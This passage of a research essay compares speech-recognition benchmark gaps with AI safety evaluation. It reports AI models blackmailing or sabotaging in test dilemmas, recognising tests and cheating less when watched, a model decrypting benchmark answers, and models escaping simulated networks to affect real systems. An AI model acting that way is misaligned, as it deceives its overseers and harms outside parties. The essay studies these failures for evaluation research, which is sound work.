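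In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), six open-weight models tended to continue AAE tweets in standard English. They also gave the AAE and standard versions different sentiment labels (positive, negative or neutral) in 15% to 53% of pairs. Bad translations could cause some of these differences, but agreement between Gemma 3's labels rose only from 84.9% to 86.6% when the researchers used only natural-sounding examples whose label stayed the same after translation into standard English and back. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found that two open-weight models' refusals and tone also depended on whether a prompt signalled identity through dialect or stated it outright.

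These studies show that dialect prejudice persisted in models newer than those of 2024, and that the amount measured depends heavily on the question asked. None of them tested the leading closed models of late 2026.

Kondapally and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to remove the prejudice by training Llama to give an AAE tweet the rating it had given the standard version. When they showed the model one tweet at a time, as in training, the gap between the ratings shrank for half of the 12 traits, but when they showed it the tweets side by side, the gap shrank for only four and grew for the other eight.

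### Training on the test and training on reasons

*Teaching Claude Why*, an Anthropic study (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), examines the same problem in alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. It uses fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. In one, the model reads a company's email, learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and finds evidence that he is having an affair.

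Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. The researchers mostly blame a gap in what its training covered. Nearly all of the relevant training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations with users, while the dilemmas required the model to use tools. The researchers tried to fix this with several kinds of extra training.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
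|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also tends to reason about its values | 3% |
| The same, with about three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | 19% |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone helped surprisingly little, even when the examples closely resembled the test. Adding reasons helped much more. The advice worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas but used only 3 million tokens (short pieces of text), compared with about 85 million for the dilemmas. Nearly all of the advice's benefit depended on the final rewrite.

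The results of the different kinds of training varied more on a separate automated audit, which covered a wider range of bad behaviour. Training on similar dilemmas didn't reduce misbehaviour there, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Kutasov and colleagues call direct training on the test risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. Extra training on AAE interviews likewise helped Whisper transcribe similar interviews but not the Princeville documentary.

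The advice resembled the test in one important way. The users in it could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight, and the model faces the same choice in the dilemmas. The researchers had also compared many sets of training data on the dilemmas, so the best result is probably partly due to selection. The separate audit is better evidence that what the model learned carried over.

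The researchers also trained a model on less closely related material: documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and stories about AI characters who behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards the model for good responses.

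Anthropic's released models fit this account. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on similar dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. This is weaker evidence because the models differ in many ways besides this training. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the dilemmas, but Kutasov and colleagues say this doesn't rule out harmful actions in situations they haven't tested.

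### How often the lessons carry over

Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher, Lindsey (2026), was more pessimistic. *Interpretability team priorities update* said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

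The two accounts are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues looked for training that carries over and reported what worked best, while Lindsey described how such efforts usually turn out. Lindsey's statement comes from a plan for future research, not an experiment, so we can't infer a specific frequency from the word "often".

Some evidence is more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods also worked on a benchmark they hadn't optimised for, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

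Public benchmarks already measure these failures, and the agents trained against several benchmarks at once, which may have favoured broader solutions. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one chip, so the models were probably far smaller than frontier models. The result shows that a fix for a known failure can carry over, but not that it will prevent a failure nobody has described.

OpenAI's researchers tested a method much like Anthropic's and got a negative result. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, they trained a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI, before the later stages that turn it into an assistant. The documents about badly behaved AI made the model behave worse in situations close to those they described, but this effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. In more realistic conversations and agent tasks, the choice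 of documents made little difference.

The later training may explain why the companies' results differ. After the documents, Anthropic trained its model with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, which could strengthen what the model had learned from them, while OpenAI trained its model in reasoning. The documents, models and tests also differed. Training models on each set of documents, followed by each kind of later training, would help to show which difference matters.

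## Models that recognise a test

A speech recogniser transcribes a recording the same way whether it comes from a customer or an auditor, but a frontier AI model can detect signs that a task is artificial and may behave differently as a result. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, or its stated belief that it is.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it and still behave as it otherwise would have. Only a change in behaviour directly biases a safety score, but it is also the hardest of the three to measure.

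### Telling tests from real use

To measure recognition, researchers usually show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine frontier models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, according to Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one:

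AUROC = P(s_test > s_real) + ½ P(s_test = s_real)

Here s is the model's rating. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents at work.

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models, using 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In the Anthropic, Google and OpenAI families, the newest model tested scored highest. All of these models now have stronger successors.

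Some of this ability may come from recognising the format. About 76% of the test transcripts were chats, compared with 56% of the real ones, so a rule that called every chat a test and everything else real would score 0.60. Style also affects how realistic a transcript seems. In a separate experiment on real transcripts, every model rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic, and which model had written a transcript explained 11% of the variation in ratings.

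Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on how well models recognise tests unprompted, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one on its own. This assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

Researchers can look inside a model instead of asking it whether it recognises a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open-weight models. They compared each model's internal activity on prompts that mentioned a real user and prompts that mentioned an evaluator, and used the difference to classify other prompts. In every model, the best layer separated real chats from an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7. Reporting the best layer makes the method look better than it is, and some layers did worse than chance.

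### Saying so

Many models reason in writing before they answer, so evaluators can count how often the reasoning mentions a test. The table includes figures reported by Li and colleagues, Vishwarupe and colleagues, and Heidari and colleagues, as well as OpenAI's results for GPT-5.2 from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Setting | Transcripts that mention a test |
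|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Tests of scheming | up to a third |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over the course of training | rose from 20% to 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One alignment evaluation | about 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Two groups of alignment evaluations | 1.2% and 26.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Real conversations | 0.018% |
| Six open-weight models | Honesty benchmark | 0.2% to 6.1%, mostly ambiguous |

How often models mention a test depends heavily on the test. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026), 11 of 15 models mentioned a test in fewer than 5% of cases under every condition.

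A model's written output can also leave out much of what the model represents internally. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe how Anthropic used an interpretability method to translate a Claude model's internal activity into words. Anthropic found signs of test recognition on about 26% of problems in a coding benchmark and 16% in a test of destructive actions, but in under 1% of real conversations. In Heidari and colleagues' study, the internal signal barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test, with correlations below 0.19. So an evaluator who discards every transcript that mentions a test can't assume that the model took the rest for real use.

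Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic document in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

### Acting on it

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, produced some of the most direct evidence on how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. They trained models not to scheme, and covert misbehaviour in tests fell. But the models also reasoned more about their situation, including whether they were in a test. Covert misbehaviour rose when the researchers suppressed this reasoning and fell when they added it. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that the improvement came at least partly from the models' awareness of the tests. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement would remain in real use, because the models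 were still being tested when some of the reasoning was removed.

A small experiment from November 2026 suggests a large effect in a much newer model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a coding task that tempted them to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

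| Model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The researcher calls the result very tentative, since it comes from one task and a couple of days' work. The sentence identifies a test but also indicates that somebody is watching the model's behaviour, which might discourage cheating even in a model that had already recognised the test.

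Other experiments showed little effect. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Knecht and colleagues added or removed statements about being tested in the reasoning of open-weight models, and the answers changed slightly at most. This is evidence against the idea that awareness always distorts results, although a model may still recognise a test after the statement is removed. Abdelnabi and Salem changed models' internal awareness directly and found effects that differed between models in both direction and size.

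Uuk and colleagues were more sceptical about the wider property of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. They rated it "weakly implausible" because the best studies they reviewed provided evidence against it. However, the models in those studies are now old.

A model that recognises a test can look safer than it is, but it can also look more capable or more dangerous. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how recognition can raise a capability score. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found and decrypted the answers. Li and colleagues add that a model might misbehave in a simulation because it expects no real consequences, in which case the test would overstate the danger.

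### The figures for Claude Mythos 5.2

In its November 2026 system card, the safety report published with a new model, Anthropic tries to measure whether the model's awareness of being tested affects what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains the method. An AI investigator examines the model's internal activity in each transcript of an automated audit. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice.

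| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the 43% and the cheating experiment concern one model.

The blogger's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 2% of transcripts, and awareness affected a choice in another 43%. The true rate is 45% if the model would have misbehaved in all of those without the awareness, but still 2% if awareness made no difference to whether it misbehaved. Readers can't distinguish between these possibilities using the scores alone.

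Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that evaluators should measure the difference in behaviour itself, whatever the model believes. For a given behaviour, such as deceiving a supervisor, they define the Evaluation Differential as

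ED = P_T − P_D

where P_T is the rate of the behaviour in test-like conditions and P_D is the rate on the same tasks in conditions like real use. In their worked example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, comfortably below a limit of 10%. If the ED is −20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25% and the model is well over the limit.

They also prove that a single average can't reveal the ED. Suppose one model always behaves well in tests and always badly in real use, while another behaves well half the time in both. Averaged over equal numbers of test-like and realistic trials, both score 50%. Ordinary benchmarks have a more basic problem because they contain no realistic trials. They estimate only P_T, so P_D has to be assumed.

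The relation between recognition and bias is easier to see if the ED is broken down. Let q_T be the share of test trials that the model takes for a test, and q_D the share of real conversations that it takes for one. Let b₁ be its rate of misbehaviour when it believes it is in a test, and b₀ the rate when it doesn't. If nothing else differs between the two settings, then

ED = (q_T − q_D)(b₁ − b₀)

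The ED is zero if believing it is being tested doesn't change the model's behaviour, however good the model is at spotting tests. It is also zero if the model suspects a test equally often in both settings.

OpenAI's work on GPT-5.2 gives values for the first bracket. When Williams and colleagues asked the model to classify transcripts, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests and 5.4% of real conversations. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled seemed to involve people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Suppose a model with these rates misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 5% when it doesn't. If q_T is 99%, it would misbehave about 1.0% of the time in tests and 4.8% in real use.

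Mistaking real use for tests therefore reduces the bias, but only slightly at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The rate may be higher for other models. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models put the probability of a test at 15% to 55% even when their instructions said they were talking to real users. But those instructions were part of an experiment, so the models were right to be suspicious. The result is better evidence that telling a model it is in real use doesn't convince it than that the false-alarm rate is higher.

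### What would confirm or refute the argument

To show that a model reacts to being tested, researchers need to give the same version of it the same tasks with and without signs of a test. They also need to check that the signs change whether the model believes it is being tested. Graders should apply one rule to both sets of answers without knowing which is which. If the rates of misbehaviour differ, researchers can remove the signs one at a time to find which ones cause the difference.

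The result that would count against the argument is a change in belief with no meaningful change in behaviour. A non-significant difference in a small study isn't enough. If the true rate is 5% in both conditions, estimating the difference to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes

n = 1.96² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 3,650

independent trials in each condition. Even then, a critic could say that the model had recognised both versions as tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues ask evaluators to check whether people can tell the two versions apart, but they admit that a model may notice features people don't. Evaluators should therefore state in advance what result would persuade them, and try several versions of "real use".

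None of the three cases that Vishwarupe and colleagues examine includes the full comparison. Anthropic published no score for Claude Opus 4.6 on matched questions from ordinary users, and its interpretability work measured recognition but not the corresponding behaviour. The OpenAI and Apollo experiment changed both the reasoning and the behaviour, but only within tests. These cases show that the problem is real, but not how large it is in deployment.

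Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to directly change its belief about whether it is being tested. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). This was a good check on the method because the researchers had planted the difference and knew what to look for, whereas nobody knows the right answer in advance when a difference arises naturally. The adjustment can also do damage, as when Heidari and colleagues' version made one model return empty responses at some strengths.

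### Tests built from real conversations

Another remedy is to build tests from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The model being tested then wrote the next reply. Automated graders checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and after release the researchers ran the same graders on the new model's real conversations. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

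These simulated conversations gave GPT-5.2 far fewer signs of a test. It recognised tests, mentioned them and reasoned about oversight at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, so it labelled at most 14% of simulated conversations as tests. Even at that rate, the bias in the earlier example would fall from 3.7 percentage points to about 0.3.

The researchers fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results from real use. The simulation predicted better than a set of deliberately difficult prompts in six of the nine categories where they could compare the two. Across all 20 categories, though, it was no better on average than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. It beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where behaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

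The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute the error mostly to technical differences between the simulation and the live product. The gap would still count as an Evaluation Differential under Vishwarupe and colleagues' definition, which ignores the cause. A gap between test and use therefore does not by itself show that a model recognised the test.

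The awareness result is also limited because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. Before a release, a new model has to continue conversations that an older model began, and the older model's style might reveal that the conversation is simulated. Li and colleagues found that differences between the models that had written the transcripts remained even after another model rewrote up to nine of the final messages.

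Past conversations can't contain requests that only a more capable model would attract. They also contain few opportunities for the rarest and worst failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 10% chance of including it. Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their actions depend on files and services that may have changed since the original conversation. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate those services. When that model had enough information about the original session, a GPT-5.4 judge could no longer distinguish its imitation from the real services.

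Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's records, but they can use public chats or collect their own records. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, were typically wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.8 for forecasts based on recent private data. The UK's AI Security Institute used its staff's sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent, for the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026).

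Those records help separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. If an odd request makes a model suspect a test, the same request from a real user should also make it suspicious, so the test may still predict how the model behaves in real use. Suspicion caused by a fake file system is a bigger problem because real users don't have one.

### Why a broader sample isn't enough

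If a speech benchmark leaves out a dialect, its developers can recruit people who speak it. Those people still speak the dialect when they are recorded, so the new recordings show how the recogniser handles it. An evaluator can similarly add languages, topics and professions to a safety test, which will reveal failures that depend on them. But if the model recognises every prompt as a test, the results won't show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real.

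Suppose a model behaves well in 10,000 independent trials. By the rule of three, its rate of misbehaviour on similar trials is probably below 0.03%. If it recognised 99% of the trials as tests, only about 100 show how it behaves when it does not recognise a test, and the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour in that situation is about 3%. If it recognised every trial as a test, the trials provide no upper bound on that rate.

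## Which lessons carry over to safety evaluations

The record of speech recognition suggests an argument about safety evaluations:

1. A test supports claims only about the people, inputs and conditions it represents, unless there is separate evidence for extending them.
2. Speech benchmarks left out many speakers, and recognisers' scores did not hold for those speakers.
3. Safety evaluations also sample narrowly.
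4. So a good safety score alone does not show that a model is safe in use.

A model with a good safety score may well be safe, but anyone who calls it safe needs evidence besides the score. This conclusion doesn't depend on the speech recognition record. The record matters because it shows how large the error can be when people assume without evidence that a score holds beyond the conditions tested.

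### Extending a result beyond its test

The premise about representation can seem too strict, because people run tests mainly to learn about untested cases. Microsoft's 2016 test had 80 speakers, and it would be unreasonable to draw no conclusions from it about other callers. Doctors likewise prescribe drugs to patients who weren't in the trials.

But a doctor has a reason to expect the same effect, because the new patient's body works in much the same way. The premise allows for reasons like this, and a record of successful predictions also counts, so it was useful for OpenAI to fix its forecasts for GPT-5.4 in advance and then compare them with real conversations. For capabilities, the reason can be that one task contains another. A model that can't find a flaw in a simple program is unlikely to carry out a long cyberattack that depends on finding several.

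Under this premise, no one can assume that a score holds for new people or conditions. Anyone who applies it to them has to give a reason, which others can then check.

### Whether leaving speakers out caused the problem

A sceptic might accept that recognisers did worse on the speakers whom benchmarks left out, but deny that the omission caused the gap. Some of the recordings were on cassette tape, and transcribers may have followed different conventions. Including these speakers in a benchmark would also have revealed the gap without closing it.

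This objection concerns the cause of the errors, but the argument assumes only that the scores didn't hold. About four-fifths of the gap in the 2020 audit remained when the taped interviews were excluded, and smaller studies found gaps on matched equipment. The cause matters more to a developer who wants to fix the problem. Some evidence suggests that leaving accents out of tests contributes to it, since new recognisers have been steadier on Mainstream US English, which their developers always test, than on most other accents.

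Microsoft's researchers never claimed parity for all speakers, but readers who heard "human parity" extended the result that far. Safety evaluators should expect readers to extend a phrase such as "low risk" in the same way, however carefully the evaluators state its conditions in the full document.

### Whether safety evaluations sample narrowly

Many safety evaluators test models on requests far more dangerous than ordinary ones instead of using a representative sample. They assume that a model that refuses the most dangerous requests will also handle the rest safely.

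Vishwarupe and colleagues show when this reasoning works. If P_T is the rate of bad behaviour in the test and P_D the rate in use, and if the test makes the behaviour at least as likely as real use does, then

P_D ≤ P_T

and the test rate is an upper limit on the rate in use. Evaluators could therefore make a strong safety claim without a representative sample, provided that they can defend the "if".

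It is difficult to show that a test is harder than real use, because it can be harder in one way and easier in another. For example, a list of English requests may be extreme in content but easy in language, since the models in the ten-language exercise generally did slightly worse in other languages. A test for deception may understate how much a model deceives in real use, because a model that recognises the test may behave better in it.

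Safeguards may also cover less than people assume. Anthropic uses separate programs called classifiers to block answers that could help someone make a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on 133 million contractor conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. The classifiers' test scores, however good, were irrelevant to those conversations. The gap doesn't show that any contractor misused a model.

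### When good behaviour carries over

A more interesting objection to the comparison is that a general-purpose model might learn something broader than a speech recogniser does, such as a principle of honesty, and apply it in situations nobody trained or tested it on. A speech recogniser learns to match sounds to words, so it struggles with sounds that were rare in its training data.

Some of Anthropic's alignment training carried over to quite different dilemmas. OpenAI had less success with a similar method, and Lindsey thinks such training often generalises poorly.

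If good behaviour does carry over, evaluators can use that as the separate evidence the first premise requires, and so extend their results. They would have to show this for the model and behaviour in question, since the record so far is mixed. More can also go wrong with a general system. An AI agent may have access to a company's email when it fails in an unfamiliar situation, whereas a speech recogniser that fails on an unfamiliar voice just prints the wrong words.

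### One success and many clean trials

In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The institute deliberately left the model's internet access on, and the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model acted outside the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes.

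One such run would have proved that the model can do this, despite the 34 clean runs. Clean runs alone would have been much less informative. If each run had the same 21% chance of a violation, an evaluator who stopped after five runs would have had a 31% chance of seeing no violations.

The rate applies only to this challenge, with internet access and without the usual safeguards, so it isn't an estimate of how often Mythos 5 does something similar for customers. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the rate is roughly 11% to 35%.

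A claim that a behavior can occur must also state the conditions in which it was observed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models broke into outside parties' systems during tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. These cases show that the models can break into real systems. They are weaker evidence that the models would do so knowing the systems were real.

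A speech company wants a high score, so outsiders should check whose voices are in the test, since a favourable sample makes a recogniser look more useful than it is. A company that tests its own model for dangerous skills benefits from a low score. Outsiders should therefore check how hard it tried to elicit those skills, because weak elicitation makes the model look less dangerous than it is.

An evaluation can miss a dangerous capability even if nobody cheats. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 2% of attempts. An evaluator who makes ten attempts has an 18% chance of seeing a success, while one who makes 200 has a 98% chance. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that when outside evaluators have only the public version of a model, its safeguards can hide what it is capable of, and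 usage limits may prevent them from running enough trials.

### Users who search for weak spots

Some users of AI models look for failures and keep using any they find, whereas people who speak a dialect aren't trying to make a speech recogniser fail. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a public reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. His statement is evidence that such users exist, but it doesn't show how many succeed, because the company can't count attempts it didn't notice.

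The average failure rate understates the risk from these users. Suppose a model gives harmful answers only to one unusual kind of request, and does so half the time. If that kind makes up one in 1,000 test prompts, the average harm rate is 0.05%. But an attacker who has found this kind of request has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of getting a harmful answer within three independent attempts.

Results by group matter more in safety evaluations than in speech recognition. A Vietnamese speaker can't easily switch to the accent a recogniser handles best and is the one harmed by its errors, whereas an attacker can switch to whichever language has the weakest safeguards and harm other people. A weakness in Kiswahili can therefore matter even to a company with few Kiswahili-speaking customers.

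Ulurmak and Kurban recommend that evaluators decide the number of attempts before a test and report results at that number. Readers can then compare a success rate after 100 attempts with other results at 100, and judge whether a real attacker would persist that long. The result still depends on the testers' skill, so a safeguard that withstands 100 attempts by one team may fail on another team's first attempt.

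For some purposes, evaluators still need the average rather than the worst case. Nobody was attacking Mythos 5 when it left the simulated network, and the rate of such accidents across ordinary tasks determines how many there will be. The uplift trials also show that not every harmful answer leads to harm. An evaluator therefore needs one test for ordinary use and another for attack, and shouldn't average their results.

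### Catastrophe has no reference transcript

Speech researchers can check a recogniser against a human transcript. Careful transcribers disagree on some words, but on too few to explain an error rate of 35%. In testing theory, criterion validity is how closely a measure agrees with an accepted standard, such as a human transcript.

Uuk and colleagues left criterion validity out of their review of evidence on loss of control because there is no accepted standard to check that evidence against. They couldn't validate their rules for combining evidence either, because they would have needed to know already how plausible loss of control is. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training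 has merely taught the models to do well on them.

As partial substitutes, evaluators can plant a bad behaviour in a model and see whether their methods find it, or check whether earlier tests predicted the incidents that have since occurred, such as the break-ins during cybersecurity tests. Both are worth doing, but a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arose by itself, and a test that predicts small incidents may not predict a catastrophe.

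The table shows which error to expect for each type of claim.

| Claim | Error to expect | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do it | Ignoring the conditions of the test | One checked success, with the conditions stated |
| The model can't do it | Missing an ability through weak elicitation | Skilled testers, many attempts, and failure on easier steps too |
| The model rarely does it in ordinary use | An unrepresentative sample, or a model that recognises the test | A sample from a stated population, results by group, and a comparison with real use |
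| The safeguards stop attackers | Testers who are less skilled or persistent than attackers | Expert attacks with a stated number of attempts |
| The risk of catastrophe is low | Unknown, because there is no standard to check against | Separate evidence on abilities, behaviour and safeguards |

### How studies of loss of control fare

The studies that Uuk and colleagues reviewed covered eight properties, including resistance to being shut down. For each study, three of the researchers independently rated three kinds of validity as reasonable, in need of caution, or insufficient, and the majority rating stood. They classed a study as "speculative" if any rating was insufficient. Otherwise, they classed its evidence as "weak" if most ratings were cautionary and "high"-quality if most were reasonable.

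Deception had the broadest evidence, with seven assessments, but their construct validity is in doubt because the models may have been reproducing a pattern that artificial prompts suggested rather than deceiving people in pursuit of a goal. In tests of situational awareness, a model that correctly answers questions about itself may only have memorised the answers.

A study has content validity if it covers the whole property it is meant to measure. Self-copying, for example, requires a model to export its own files and then adapt to a new environment, so a test of the export alone would be incomplete. Only two studies addressed self-copying, and their results conflicted. For agency, persuasion, self-preservation and goal misgeneralisation (pursuing a goal that only looked right in training), the evidence came from narrow experiments, few studies, or both.

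External validity was the weakest, with no study rated highly.

As a result, no study that found a dangerous property was rated above "weak". The only study rated higher found evidence against situational awareness.

The overall verdict on loss of control, "weakly plausible", describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the event. The scale also suits claims about a whole population better than claims that something can happen at all. A study in an artificial setting can prove that a model is able to deceive somebody under those conditions, but an insufficient rating for external validity would make it "speculative", the same label as a poor study that found nothing. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can lose information in this way.

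They had chosen the studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results, yet they still found the evidence weak. They conclude that regulators should fund better evaluations and shouldn't demand the same standard of evidence for every type of risk. That is reasonable when a realistic test would be dangerous. But a lower standard makes it harder to say what evidence would justify less concern, so regulators who adopt one should specify that in advance.

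### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Companies rarely base their safety claims on a single score. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, which covers its models up to 15 July, rates the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low. The company rated it very low in February.

Anthropic supports the rating with eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misbehaviour it knows about should cause little harm, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If such misalignment existed, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

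In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

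That last doubt is the most serious, because a passing result is informative only if a dangerous model would probably have failed. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and that a well-behaved model passes an audit 95% of the time. The table shows the evaluator's updated probability of misalignment after the model passes.

| Chance that a misaligned model passes | Belief in misalignment after a pass |
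|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 6.6% |
| 95% | 10% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why METR could doubt the methods without accusing Anthropic of misreporting the results. In the bottom row, the audit provides no evidence.

Limited capability is a better reason for reassurance because it doesn't depend on a model's good intentions. A model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe in that respect even if it behaves differently outside tests. This reasoning can still fail if models hide their abilities, and Anthropic says in the report's limitations that hidden abilities may be stronger than it believes.

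This reassurance is also temporary. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the length of software task AI models can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would have more than doubled in the four months between the risk report's cut-off date and their estimate. They also find that capabilities are getting harder to measure, so evaluators may not notice promptly when the argument no longer holds.

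The researchers called the October review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and didn't test the models. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and the researchers didn't change their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. Examples missing from the public version of the report led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than an outsider would conclude from that version alone.

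METR's other reviews of Anthropic follow a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about AI models automating research, partly because of a survey's sample size and framing. In November, after getting much more access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

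### Stating the target population and reporting by group

Because a test supports claims only about what it represents, evaluators should state the target population next to the result. A useful statement includes the model version, the languages, the tools, the safeguards in force, and whether the users were ordinary people or attackers. For Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers, it would also have specified which conversations the classifiers ran on. Writing such a statement takes little effort, although a company may dislike how narrow it makes the claim look. The statement can't make the sample more representative, and it won't reveal a gap that nobody in the company knows about.

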